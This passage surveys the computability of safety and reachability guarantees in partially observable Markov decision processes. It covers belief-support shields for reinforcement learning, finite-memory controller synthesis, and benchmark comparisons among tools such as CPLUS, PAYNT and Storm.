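An algorithm can compute in polynomial time the highest probability of staying safe for ever in a finite MDP. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, contrast this with POMDPs, where the corresponding problem is undecidable. The belief MDP represents the POMDP exactly, but it has infinitely many states, so the algorithm for finite MDPs doesn't apply.

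The difficulty is already present when the controller sees nothing at all. A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine that reads a word letter by letter and jumps at random between finitely many states, with a separate transition matrix $M_a$ for each letter $a$. It accepts a word if it finishes in an accepting state. The emptiness problem, which *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) formulates, asks whether there is a word $a_1 a_2 \dots a_n$ with

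$$d_0^{\top} M_{a_1} M_{a_2} \cdots M_{a_n}\, \alpha > \xi ,$$

where $d_0$ is the starting distribution, $\alpha$ is now a vector with a 1 for each accepting state, and $\xi$ is the required probability. No algorithm solves this for all automata.

If we treat its letters as actions, the automaton is a POMDP with a single observation. The controller learns nothing along the way, so its plan is a list of actions, which is a word. We can add a "stop" action that sends accepting states to a target and all other states to a dead end, so that the probability of accepting a word becomes the probability of reaching the target. An algorithm that could decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability above $\xi$ would therefore solve the emptiness problem. If the target is the unsafe set, the same algorithm would decide whether *every* policy keeps the probability of reaching it at or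 below $\xi$.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) traces the difficulty to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. It turns a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer, into a POMDP with one observation. If the machine halts, repeating a certain word often enough pushes the acceptance probability above a fixed threshold. If it never halts, the probability stays below the threshold for every word. Trying longer and longer words would therefore eventually confirm that a machine halts, but no finite search can confirm that it doesn't.

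An approximate answer would be enough for most engineers, but whether one is possible depends on whether the guarantee is for some policy or for every policy. Fijalkow and colleagues report that no algorithm can reliably tell whether the highest probability of reaching a target is above ⅔ or below ⅓. If the target is $U$, this rules out approximating the *lowest* safety probability. They also credit Nathalie Bertrand and colleagues (2025) with showing that the *highest* safety probability can be approximated in every POMDP. An earlier remark by Chatterjee and colleagues that even approximation is impossible is true only of reaching a target.

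Safety over $H$ steps is at least as likely as safety forever, so the finite-horizon calculation gives upper bounds. Lower bounds come from having the controller act for $n$ steps and then commit to a policy that is certain to keep some set of possible states safe. The two bounds meet as $H$ and $n$ grow, because a run that keeps facing a fixed minimum risk has zero probability of staying safe forever.

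| What one wants to know | Finite MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of staying safe for $H$ steps | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest probability of staying safe for ever | Polynomial time | Threshold undecidable, approximation possible |
| Lowest probability of staying safe for ever | Polynomial time | Threshold undecidable, approximation impossible |
| Whether some policy is safe with probability exactly 1 | Polynomial time | Decidable in exponential time from the possible states alone |

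An engineer certifying an arbitrary controller can still use the MDP's lowest safety probability as a lower bound. Adding a goal makes designing a single controller harder, because reach-avoid tasks include reaching a target as a special case.

### Restrictions that make the problem solvable

The undecidability proofs rely on uncertainty that can keep building up, and several classes of POMDP limit it.

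The easiest cases are those where the belief MDP is effectively finite. If transitions and observations are deterministic and only the starting state is unknown, the controller can reach only finitely many beliefs. If the controller sees the state after a fixed delay, the last state it saw and the actions taken since then form the state of an ordinary MDP.

Fijalkow and colleagues study a larger class, *posterior-deterministic* POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once a controller knows the state, it never loses track of it. The hazard example belongs to this class if the process starts from a 50–50 belief about the side, but not if it starts in a state from which the side is drawn at random. A robot whose wheels can slip undetected is outside the class, because the same observation can follow a successful move or a failed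 one.

For this class they prove that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target to any accuracy. It explores the belief MDP from the initial belief and keeps upper and lower bounds on that probability. The difficult parts are those where the controller could stay forever. In these parts, either the controller can become increasingly sure which group of states it is in, or only finitely many beliefs are possible. In the first case, the value is the average of the values the controller would have if it knew the group. In the hazard example, the robot can look until it is almost sure which side the hazard is on, so the value is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. No policy attains this value, but policies that look enough times come arbitrarily close. The algorithm takes triply exponential time, so the result is about what is possible in principle.

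Another approach is to require that the controller sometimes learns the state exactly. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) calls a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the controller can work out the current state infinitely often with probability 1. A system that keeps visibly resetting to a known state has this property. But the wait can be long. In one of the paper's examples, which has $n+2$ states, the controller cannot learn the state exactly before step $2^n - 1$, which is more than a million steps for 22 states.

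The strong version requires every transition to have some chance of revealing the new state to the controller. For example, if each look at the hazard had a 10% chance of revealing with certainty which side it was on, a robot that waited for such a look would get past with probability 1. It would need more than 44 looks less than 1% of the time.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, use the strong version, which fits sensors that report either the exact value or nothing, such as a link that drops messages at random. They cite a 2026 result showing that the quantitative analysis of these POMDPs can be done in exponential time for a family of objectives that includes safety and reaching a target. They contribute an exponential-time algorithm that approximates the long-run average reward, which no algorithm can approximate for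 POMDPs in general.

They also prove that the problem remains hard with revelations. Starting from any POMDP, they add transitions that reveal the state and transitions that visibly reset the process, and they give a reward of 1 per step until the process fails. If some policy was certain to be safe in the original POMDP, the best average reward is 1. Otherwise every policy eventually fails, because each reset gives it another chance to fail, and the average is 0. Even a rough approximation of the best average reward therefore shows whether the original POMDP had a safe policy, and deciding that is known to take exponential time in the worst case.

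### Approximations with a stated error

For general POMDPs, many error bounds depend on discounting, which multiplies a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\lambda^t$ for some $\lambda < 1$. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review methods that divide the space of beliefs into finitely many cells and solve the resulting finite MDP. Under continuity conditions, the policy they obtain is worse than the best one by at most

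$$\frac{2K_1}{(1-\lambda)^2\,(1-\lambda K_2)}\;\bar{L} .$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the largest distance between two beliefs in the same cell. $K_1$ measures how sharply the cost varies with the state, and $K_2$ measures how far apart one step can move two similar beliefs. The bound requires $\lambda K_2 < 1$. They also give bounds for policies that use only a finite window of recent history.

Safety without a time limit has no discount, since a late failure counts as much as an early one. Chakraborty and colleagues show that discounted rewards can approximate safety arbitrarily closely but never exactly. A simple encoding gives a reward of $1-\lambda$ for each safe step, so a run that never fails gets a discounted total of 1. A run that fails after 100 steps should get 0, but it gets 0.63 with $\lambda = 0.99$ and 0.01 with $\lambda = 0.9999$. Accuracy thus requires $\lambda$ close to 1, but the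 bound above is then useless, because its factor $1/(1-\lambda)^2$ is 100 million at $\lambda = 0.9999$.

The verification tools PRISM and Storm avoid discounting and compute upper and lower bounds on the true probability from finite approximations of the belief MDP. The bounds are always valid, but Fijalkow and colleagues point out that they are not guaranteed to converge. Barrier functions over beliefs can also give valid bounds without solving the dynamic programme.

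Lesser and Abate, in *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Safety Specifications using Observers*, replace the belief with a single best estimate of the state and pay for the simplification with a safety margin. They first bound by $\delta$ the probability that the estimate is ever more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true state during $N$ steps. They then shrink the safe region by $\varepsilon$ on all sides and design a controller, as if for a fully observed system, that keeps the *estimate* inside the smaller region. The true state leaves the original region only if the estimate leaves the smaller one or the error exceeds $\varepsilon$, so

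$$\Pr(\text{state stays safe}) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{estimate stays in the smaller region}) - \delta .$$

If the estimate stays inside the region with probability 0.97 and $\delta = 0.02$, the system is safe with probability at least 0.95. Lesser and Abate apply the method to heating two rooms when only the first has a thermometer, whose readings are noisy. The method needs an estimator whose errors would die down if no new noise arrived. It also needs a limited horizon, because their bound on $\delta$ gets worse as $N$ grows. A small $\delta$ also requires a large $\varepsilon$, which can shrink the region too much for the controller to keep the estimate inside it.

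## Tracking only which states are possible

The belief MDP is infinite because the probabilities in a belief can take infinitely many values. A controller that must be safe with probability exactly 1 can ignore these values and track only the *belief support*, the set of states that could be the true one. A finite POMDP has finitely many belief supports.

Suppose the support is $B$, the controller takes action $a$ and it then receives observation $z$. The new support is

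$$B_{a,z} = \{\, s' : O(s') = z \text{ and } P(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

After action $a$ and observation $z$, the controller lists every state it could have reached from $B$ and removes those that would have produced a different observation, leaving $B_{a,z}$. The states of the *belief-support MDP* are these sets of possible states, and action $a$ can lead from $B$ to any non-empty $B_{a,z}$. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, give these transitions arbitrary positive probabilities, since the results don't depend on the exact values.

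Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, describe a robot with noisy sensors on a slippery grid. A move east takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. After one move from the first cell of a row, its support is the second and third cells. The fifth cell contains an obstacle, which the robot would hit if it were in the third cell and slipped again. A second move east is therefore unsafe, although two moves east from the first cell end at the obstacle only 4% of the time.

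### Why the probabilities don't matter

For a policy $\sigma$ and a starting belief $b$, the probability of a violation is an average over the possible starting states:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^{\sigma}(\text{enter } U) = \sum_s b(s)\, \Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma}(\text{enter } U) .$$

No term is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when the violation probability is zero from every state with $b(s) > 0$. The size of a positive $b(s)$ doesn't matter, so a policy that is safe with probability 1 from one belief is also safe with probability 1 from every other belief with the same support.

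The same holds at later steps. If a support that the policy can reach contains an unsafe state, then some possible route leads into $U$, and because that route is finite, it has positive probability. A policy is therefore safe with probability 1 exactly when no support it can reach contains an unsafe state. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that one can equally imagine an opponent choosing each transition from the possible ones.

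Reaching a goal with probability 1 is slightly different because endless runs that miss the goal are allowed if their total probability is 0. Someone who tosses a coin until it comes up heads will succeed with probability 1, although an opponent who chose the results could make every toss tails. Junges and colleagues show that supports are still enough for this task, including when the controller must also avoid bad states, but the calculation has to allow for such endless runs.

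### The number of supports and the difficulty of the problem

A POMDP with $n$ states has at most $2^n - 1$ supports. The number is usually smaller because all states in a support share an observation. The hazard POMDP has nine states and so 511 non-empty sets of states. If the start, the state past the hazard and the collision each have their own observation, only 12 of those sets are supports, and the robot can reach only six of them. But the number grows quickly. One benchmark that Junges and colleagues use has 65 states, four observations and about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ supports.

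This growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. Chatterjee and colleagues compare what it takes to decide whether some policy achieves an objective with probability 1 (*almost-sure winning*) or merely with probability above 0 (*positive winning*):

| Objective in a POMDP | Probability exactly 1 | Probability above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe for ever | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
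| Reach a target | EXPTIME-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Visit a target infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Leave a safe set only finitely often | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

"EXPTIME-complete" means that the problem can be solved in exponential time and that some instances require it. The easy entry is reaching a target with positive probability. This can be decided by searching a graph for any path to the target, because a controller that acts at random has some chance of following that path.

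A safe controller may also need exponentially many memory states. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a process that enters one of $n$ loops, whose lengths are the first $n$ prime numbers, without showing the controller which loop it is in. In the last state of loop $i$, action $i$ is fatal. One further action is safe only in the last state of a loop. The controller can count its steps and pick an action whose loop can't be at its end. This works until the count is a multiple of all the primes, when only the further action is safe. With six loops the model has 43 states, but the controller has to count to 30,030. (The process may return to the start at any step, but the controller can never rule out that it won't.)

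Supports are not enough to decide whether the controller can stay safe with *positive* probability. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with four states and no choices. The process starts in state 0 and can move to state 1 or state 2, which look the same. From state 1 it can move to the unsafe state 3, but from state 2 it stays safe forever, so the safety probability is positive. In the belief-support MDP, however, the support $\{1,2\}$ leads either back to itself or to $\{3\}$, so the process ends up in $\{3\}$ with probability 1. Merging the two states applies the risk in state 1 to runs that are in state 2. The solution is to first compute the states from which the controller could stay safe with probability 1 if it knew the process was in that state. A graph search then shows whether the process can reach one of these states without a violation.

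### Computing a winning region

A *winning region* is a set of supports from each of which some policy succeeds with probability 1. For safety alone, one can find the largest such region by elimination. Start with all supports that contain no unsafe state:

$$W_0 = \{B : B \cap U = \emptyset\} .$$

Then repeatedly delete every support from which each action might lead outside the current set:

$$W_{i+1} = \{B \in W_i : \text{for some } a, \text{ every non-empty } B_{a,z} \text{ is in } W_i\} .$$

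When a round deletes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the support in $W$:

$$\nu(B) = \{a : \text{every non-empty } B_{a,z} \text{ is in } W\} .$$

A shield that checked only whether the next state could be unsafe might lead the controller into a state where the shield permits no action. The elimination used here prevents this by removing any support with no permitted action.

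The elimination also shows that if no policy is perfectly safe, policies can't come arbitrarily close to perfect safety. If the initial support is not in $W$, every policy risks a violation within at most as many steps as there are supports. The probability of a violation is at least that of the least likely possible path of that length, so the highest safety probability is strictly below 1. The robot that looks more and more often before passing the hazard can come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it only because its task requires passing the hazard as well as staying safe.

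If the controller must also reach a goal, the region must be *productive*, meaning that every support in it has a path to the goal that uses only permitted actions. Even then, a shield can't force the controller to make progress. Junges and colleagues prove that the controller reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is *fair*, meaning that whenever a support keeps recurring, the controller keeps trying every permitted action there. A learning program is fair if it always gives every permitted action a nonzero probability.

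### Finding the region with a satisfiability solver

Listing $10^{17}$ supports is out of the question, so Junges and colleagues search for policies on the POMDP itself. They start with policies that depend only on the current observation and use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. One set of variables, $A_{z,a}$, records whether the policy may take action $a$ after observation $z$. Another, $C_s$, records whether the process may reach state $s$. The formula requires that:

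- the policy has at least one action for every observation;
- $C_s$ is false for every bad state;
- if $C_s$ and $A_{O(s),a}$ are true, then $C_{s'}$ is true for every state $s'$ that $a$ can lead to;
- every reached state outside the goal has a possible successor with a lower rank, where the rank is a number that falls along some path to the goal.

When the solver finds a solution, the reached states with a given observation form a winning support. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so the method stores only the largest winning supports. It can merge two of them only when the same policy works for both. For example, the robot can get past a hazard that it knows is on the left, or one that it knows is on the right, but it has no certain way past a hazard that could be on either side.

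For many supports, a policy needs memory. In an example from Junges and colleagues, three cells of a small maze look the same. The goal is south of the middle cell, and traps are south of the outer two. A robot that knows it is in one of the outer cells has to go north, around and then south through the middle cell, so it has to act differently in cells that look the same. The solver first finds a policy that works from the cells just north of the outer two. The method then adds a *shortcut*, an imaginary action that leads to the goal from states where the known policy works and to a trap from all others. On the next run, the solver finds that the robot can go north and take the shortcut, which stands for following the first policy from there. Repeating this builds complicated policies out of simple ones.

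Every region the method finds is valid, even if the method is stopped early. The method may miss some winning supports, in which case the shield is stricter than necessary but still safe. It finished on all 12 benchmark instances within a 15-minute limit. The largest had 13,021 states and about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ supports, and took 745 seconds. Standard verification of the belief-support MDP, using a compressed representation, finished on only three of the 12.

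A planner with a limited horizon can do less computation. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists only the supports reachable within $H$ steps of the current belief and works backwards from the last step. It computes a new shield this way as its predictions of other agents' movements change.

### The transition graph is enough

Updating a support requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. An engineer can therefore build the shield from the POMDP's graph alone. For example, a robot's designers may know that its wheels can slip long before they know how often this happens.

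Carr and colleagues work out which errors in the graph are acceptable. If the task is only to avoid bad states, the graph may contain transitions that don't exist, since these only make the supports larger and the shield more restrictive. It must not omit any real transition, because the support could then exclude the true state and the shield might permit a fatal action. (One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the formal definition is correct.) If the controller must also reach a goal, the graph has to be exact, because its only path to the goal might depend on a transition that doesn't exist.

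### Shielded learning in six grid worlds

At the 2023 AAAI conference, Carr and colleagues presented experiments with five deep reinforcement learning methods, with and without a shield, on six grid worlds from Junges and colleagues. The robot's tasks include evading a faster pursuer, travelling without running out of fuel, and finding an exit among traps it can't see. Some learners also received the current support as an extra input. Computing each shield took at most a few minutes.

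For REINFORCE, the method they report in most detail, they counted violations over 5,000 episodes and averaged the counts across the six worlds. An episode could contain at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly removed | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually removed | 27 | 5 |

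The zeros follow from the theorem when the graph is exact, so they mainly confirm that the implementation works. The last two rows are more surprising. In both, the learner had the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. When the shield was removed suddenly, the learner still caused many accidents, apparently because it had never had to learn which actions the shield was blocking. When Carr and colleagues instead applied the shield with a steadily falling probability, the learner picked up most of the shield's restrictions. There were still five violations, and nothing guarantees that the number will stay small once the shield is gone.

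Shields also sped up learning in most of the worlds. Among the hidden traps, a robot moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps and so collected a reward it could learn from. Giving the learner the support as an input helped less and didn't make it safe, because it still had to try an action to find out that it was dangerous.

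The shield helped only a little in the pursuit world. Random movement reached the goal in 8% of episodes with the shield and about 1% without it, and the trained agent did only slightly better with the shield than without it. Most of the collisions the shield prevented were very unlikely anyway. When the researchers made the worlds fully observable, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six, even without a shield, so the difficulty came mostly from the hidden state.

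These were small worlds with known graphs. Later work has extended the approach to larger problems, partly by building shields from separate parts (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*). Sheng and colleagues combine shields with a planner that represents its belief as a sample of possible states. They warn that the sample may miss an unsafe state, so the guarantee holds only approximately when the shield checks the sample just once before planning. A state with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 independent samples about 37% of the time, and the shield would then treat it as impossible.

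### The price of ignoring probabilities

Any reading in the hazard example might be wrong, so the support contains both sides no matter how many times the robot looks. If the first ten readings are all "left", the odds that they are correct are about 3.5 billion to one, but the support is the same as after one reading.

In this example, 11 of the 12 supports don't contain the collision, and the first round of elimination deletes none of them because looking is always safe. At every support that contains both sides, the shield lets the robot look forever but never move. If the robot must also get past the hazard, the region has to be productive, which eliminates the start and every support that contains both sides. This leaves the state past the hazard and the six supports in which the side is known, none of which the robot can ever reach.

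The method's answer is correct, since no policy gets past the hazard with probability exactly 1. But it depends on the difference between certainty and near certainty, which may matter little in practice. If a look occasionally revealed the side for certain, as in the strongly revealing POMDPs of Belly and colleagues, the support would shrink to that side and the shield would permit the correct move. The method therefore works with a sensor that is blank 99% of the time but never wrong, yet gets no benefit from one that is right 99% of the time. In one comparison of shields for controllers with imperfect perception, support-based shields blocked almost every run.

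One could treat sufficiently unlikely errors as impossible. In the hazard example, suppose the model excludes cases where wrong readings outnumber right ones by three. The robot may then move once one side leads by three readings, and it hits the hazard with probability $1/(1+9^3)$, or about 0.14%. This risk may well be acceptable, but the shield's guarantee of certainty is false, and calculating the real risk again requires the probabilities.

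Small probabilities also matter for some objectives that require certainty. Suppose the robot faces an endless series of hazards, of which it must pass infinitely many and may hit only finitely many. At the $n$-th hazard, it can take readings until one side leads by $n$, which leaves a $1/(1+9^n)$ risk of hitting the hazard. These risks add up to less than 1/8, so with probability 1 the robot hits only finitely many hazards. The supports look the same at every hazard, so they don't reflect the shrinking risk. Belly and colleagues use a similar example to show that the belief-support MDP can miss a successful policy. In other cases, it indicates success where none is possible. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), which uses supports for these more general goals, therefore adds a check that a policy succeeds from every underlying state.

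The policy in this example needs unlimited memory, because it has to wait for an ever larger lead. According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), the problem of ensuring that bad states occur only finitely often is undecidable in general, but solvable in exponential time for controllers with finite memory.

### When the controller sees the state but doesn't know the model

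Partial observation can also come from uncertainty about the model. In a *multi-environment MDP*, the controller sees the state but doesn't know which of several transition functions $P_1, \dots, P_m$ is the real one. For example, the obstacle in a robot's path might be in one of several places, or experts might disagree about how a system behaves. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, look for a single policy that reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment.

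Making the environment part of the state turns the problem into a POMDP. Its states are pairs $(s,i)$, where $i$ is the environment and never changes, and the controller observes only $s$. The initial probabilities of the environments don't affect the answer, because an average of success probabilities is 1 only if each is 1. They do matter for lower thresholds. For example, a robot that always goes right is safe with probability 0.5 on average over the two positions of the hazard, but with probability 0 in one of them.

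The controller now has to track only the set $J$ of environments that fit what it has seen. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the new set is

$$J' = \{\, i \in J : P_i(s,a,s') > 0 \,\} .$$

This set can only shrink, whereas in a general POMDP the set of possible states can grow again. In one of the paper's examples, the controller could be in any of three environments and can ask two questions. The answer to the first question either identifies environment 1 or leaves environments 2 and 3, and the second question distinguishes between those two. The controller can then take the action that leads to the target in that environment.

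Because $J$ can shrink at most $m-1$ times before a single environment is left, an algorithm can solve the problem recursively, starting with the smaller sets. This algorithm uses only polynomial memory, and van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, compared with EXPTIME-complete for general POMDPs. An earlier result gives a polynomial-time algorithm for exactly two environments.

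Carrying out the policy may still take a lot of memory. In another of their examples, $2n$ environments form $n$ pairs, and each of the first $n$ steps rules out one member of a pair. The controller then has $n$ guesses to find the real environment among the $n$ that remain, so it has to remember exactly which ones they are, which takes at least $2^n$ memory states.

The hazard problem is a multi-environment MDP, with the latest reading as the visible state and the two sides as the two environments. Every reading is possible in both environments, so $J$ never shrinks. The same happens whenever two environments have the same transition graph and differ only in their probabilities. For example, a robot might slip 5% of the time on one floor and 20% of the time on another. After a few hundred moves, it would be almost certain which floor the robot was on, but both would remain in $J$.

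## Finite-memory controllers and the return to a finite model

Tracking only the possible states gives a finite model, but the only guarantee it supports is that the system is certain to stay safe. Limiting the controller's memory instead keeps the probabilities and still gives a finite model. A finite POMDP and a finite-memory controller together form a finite Markov chain, whose safety probability can be computed exactly.

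### The product of a controller and a POMDP

A finite-state controller has a finite set $N$ of memory states, a starting memory state $n_0$ and two functions, $\gamma$ and $\delta$. When it is in memory state $n$ and receives observation $z$, it takes action $\gamma(n,z)$ and moves to memory state $\delta(n,z)$. The memory might hold a step count, the last few observations or which door a robot came through.

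The *product chain* has a state for every pair $(s,n)$ of a POMDP state and a memory state. With $z = O(s)$, its transitions are

$$\Pr\big((s,n) \to (s',\delta(n,z))\big) = P\big(s,\gamma(n,z),s'\big),$$

and all others have probability 0. If the controller picks actions and memory states at random, those probabilities multiply too. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, give an example in which the controller takes an action with probability 0.5, the action leads to a particular state with probability 0.6, and the controller keeps its memory state with probability 0.5. The transition in the product chain therefore has probability 0.15.

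The chain includes the hidden state $s$ only for the analysis. The controller gains no information from it, because its action in each pair depends only on $n$ and $z$. No actions remain to be chosen in the chain, so the safety probability can be computed by solving a system of linear equations. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this check takes polynomial time in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller.

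### A robot that counts its readings

In the hazard example, the controller can be a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one when a look gives "left", and goes down by one when a look gives "right". The robot goes right when the counter reaches 2 and left when it reaches −2. The counter has five values, whereas the belief of a robot that keeps looking can take infinitely many.

Suppose the hazard is on the left. Two looks take the counter from 0 to 2 with probability 0.81, to −2 with probability 0.01, and back to 0 with probability 0.18, in which case the robot is where it started. The probability that it looks forever is 0, so it hits the hazard with probability

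$$\frac{0.01}{0.81 + 0.01} = \frac{1}{82} \approx 1.2\% .$$

The same holds if the hazard is on the right. The robot needs about 2.4 looks on average. If the ends are at −3 and 3 instead, the failure probability falls to 1/730 and the average rises to about 3.7 looks. This failure probability is the same as the one already given for a lead of three readings.

The first calculation certifies the counter that stops at 2, but it doesn't rule out better controllers. The counter that stops at 3, for example, is safer. This example has no best controller, because moving the ends further out always lowers the risk. In a less familiar problem, a disappointing result from the product chain could mean either that the task is hard or that the designer picked a poor controller. An upper bound from another method, such as the best safety probability of the underlying MDP, can sometimes help distinguish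 these cases.

### Leaving the controller's choices open

One can analyse many controllers at once by leaving some of their choices as unknowns. Suppose the robot may also go early: when the counter is at 1 or −1, it goes away from the indicated side with probability $p$ and looks again otherwise. With the hazard on the left, the counter now moves from 1 to 2 with probability $0.9(1-p)$. Solving the chain with $p$ left in gives the failure probability

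$$f(p) = \frac{1+9p}{82+18p},$$

which rises from 1/82 at $p=0$ to 1/10 at $p=1$, where the robot always goes after one look.

In a *parametric Markov chain*, the transition probabilities are formulas instead of numbers. Junges and colleagues show how to build one for any POMDP and any number $k$ of memory states. POMDP states that produce the same observation share their parameters, so the controller can't treat them differently. They prove that replacing the parameters with valid numbers produces exactly the product chains of the controllers with $k$ memory states. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) describes searching for parameter values and searching for these controllers as equivalent problems. Tools built for parametric chains can therefore find POMDP controllers.

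Fixing $k$ makes the search decidable, but Junges and colleagues report that it is NP-hard even for controllers with no memory. Their bound on the number of parameters grows with $k^2$.

These controllers may choose actions at random, which can help when memory is limited. In the six-cell grid from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot with no memory fails if it always makes the same move, but if it picks between south and east at random, it will sometimes go east and then south at the right moment.

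A parametric chain can also show how much a controller can vary and still meet its requirement. In the example, every $p$ up to about 0.38 keeps the failure probability at or below 5%. Junges and colleagues call a set of controllers that all meet the requirement a *permissive* controller, which is useful when the machine might not follow its instructions exactly. Proving that *no* parameter values meet a requirement would rule out every controller with $k$ memory states, but not those with more.

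### Finite memory is enough, but nobody knows how much

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy stays safe forever with probability above a threshold $\alpha$, then some finite-state controller does too. Restricting the search to finite memory therefore doesn't rule out any threshold that some policy can exceed.

The proof uses the same kind of two-stage policy that gives lower bounds on safety without a time limit. The new controller copies the original policy for up to $d$ steps, and as soon as its belief allows a policy that is certain to be safe, it switches to that policy. Both stages need only finite memory, and if $d$ is large enough, the controller is still safe with probability above $\alpha$.

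The theorem gives no upper bound on $d$. Trying all controllers with one memory state, then two, and so on, would eventually find a good one if one exists. Otherwise the search would run forever, which is why the theorem doesn't contradict undecidability.

### Learning a controller and then checking it

Trying every controller in order of size is hopeless when the task needs dozens of memory states. Chakraborty and colleagues use a planner to suggest actions and a learning algorithm to turn the suggestions into a finite-state controller. Their method, CPLUS, adapts $L^*$, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns a finite automaton by asking questions about it. It works as follows:

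1. **Collect actions.** A sampling-based planner called DESPOT simulates possible futures and suggests an action for each of a small set of histories. CPLUS stores the answers in a table.
2. **Build a controller.** Histories with the same entries in the table become one memory state. If a continuation of a history matches no existing row, CPLUS adds a row and runs the planner again.
3. **Check it.** The model checker Storm computes the safety probability of the product chain. If it exceeds the threshold, CPLUS returns the controller.
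4. **Find the mistake.** Otherwise Storm returns a finite set of unsafe paths that are together likely enough to break the requirement. CPLUS looks along them for a history where the controller and the planner choose different actions, adds the relevant observations to the table and returns to the second step. If there is no such history, it reports failure.

On the twelve-cell grid described earlier, with a threshold of 0.7, CPLUS first builds a controller that always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, well above the 0.3 that the threshold allows. The planner would have turned upwards after three moves. CPLUS adds this difference to its table and builds a controller with four memory states, which is safe with probability 0.729.

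Only the third step guarantees that a returned controller is safe. The planner maximises a discounted reward, which only approximates safety. With its default discount factor of 0.95, a failure 50 steps ahead counts for less than 8% of an immediate one. A poor policy from the planner can stop CPLUS from finding a controller, but it can't make an unsafe one pass the check. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS finishes if the planner's own policy needs only finite memory and beats the threshold by some margin, given a suitable discount factor. They don't calculate that margin for their benchmarks. If CPLUS reports failure or runs out of time, a safe controller may still exist.

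The experiments compare CPLUS with PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, and with Storm's own exploration of the belief MDP. CPLUS and PAYNT had 600 seconds per problem. The grid worlds below have holes in a tenth of their cells, and the robot can't tell the safe cells apart. In the hallway, the robot must go right 50 times and then down. In the card game, the deck contains an extra copy of one card, and the player must work out which card it is from random draws.

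| Problem and threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | PAYNT | Best probability found by Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 grids, 0.2 | 5 of 5, about 7 s | 5 of 5, 0.01 s | 0 |
| 20 × 20 grids, 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, 0.01 s | 0 |
| Long hallway, 0.99 | 53 memory states, 139 s | None found | 1.00 |
| Four cards, 0.5 | 356 memory states, 225 s | None found | 0.56 |
| Five cards, 0.5 | None found | None found | 0.51 |

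PAYNT does well when a tiny controller is enough, as it usually is on the grids, and fails when the robot has to count to 50. Storm does well when the robot has to count but fails on the grids, where it explored millions of beliefs without finding a useful policy because it had no safe way to continue where its exploration stopped. On every benchmark in the paper's main tables, at least one of these two tools met the threshold faster than CPLUS did. The case for CPLUS is that it copes with both kinds of problem and returns a verified controller that takes little computation to run. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend it as one tool among several, and say that it struggles when there are many different observations.

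Using Storm's policy instead of DESPOT to suggest actions often helps. On the four-card game, it reduced the controller from 356 memory states to 108, while Storm's belief MDP had 2,526 states.

### Histories as states

CPLUS searches for a controller and then builds a finite chain to check it. Another approach is to build a finite MDP first and solve that. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) starts from the *history MDP*, whose states are histories. Like the belief MDP, this MDP represents the POMDP exactly and has infinitely many states.

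The MDP whose states are the POMDP's histories can be reduced to a finite one if every history longer than some length $k$ is equivalent to a shorter one. Two histories are equivalent if every action has the same expected reward after both and leads to each group of equivalent histories with the same probability. The groups can then serve as the memory states of a controller, and an optimal policy for the finite MDP is optimal for the POMDP.

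In the hazard example, the belief depends only on how far one side leads, so each possible lead is one group, and there are infinitely many groups. But if the robot has to go as soon as one side leads by two, only five leads are possible, and the counter records everything the belief depends on.

"Safe" means something different in the paper's title. Simão and colleagues use data collected by an existing controller to look for a new one whose expected discounted reward is, with high probability, not much worse. Where there is too little data about an action, the new controller copies the old one. If the old controller crashes often, the new one may crash about as often.

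### Keeping only the most recent observations

When no finite set of histories is exactly sufficient, a designer can still keep only the last $N$ observations and actions. Kara and Yüksel replace the belief from $N$ steps ago with a fixed guess, so that each window of recent observations and actions determines a belief. These windows become the states of a finite MDP.

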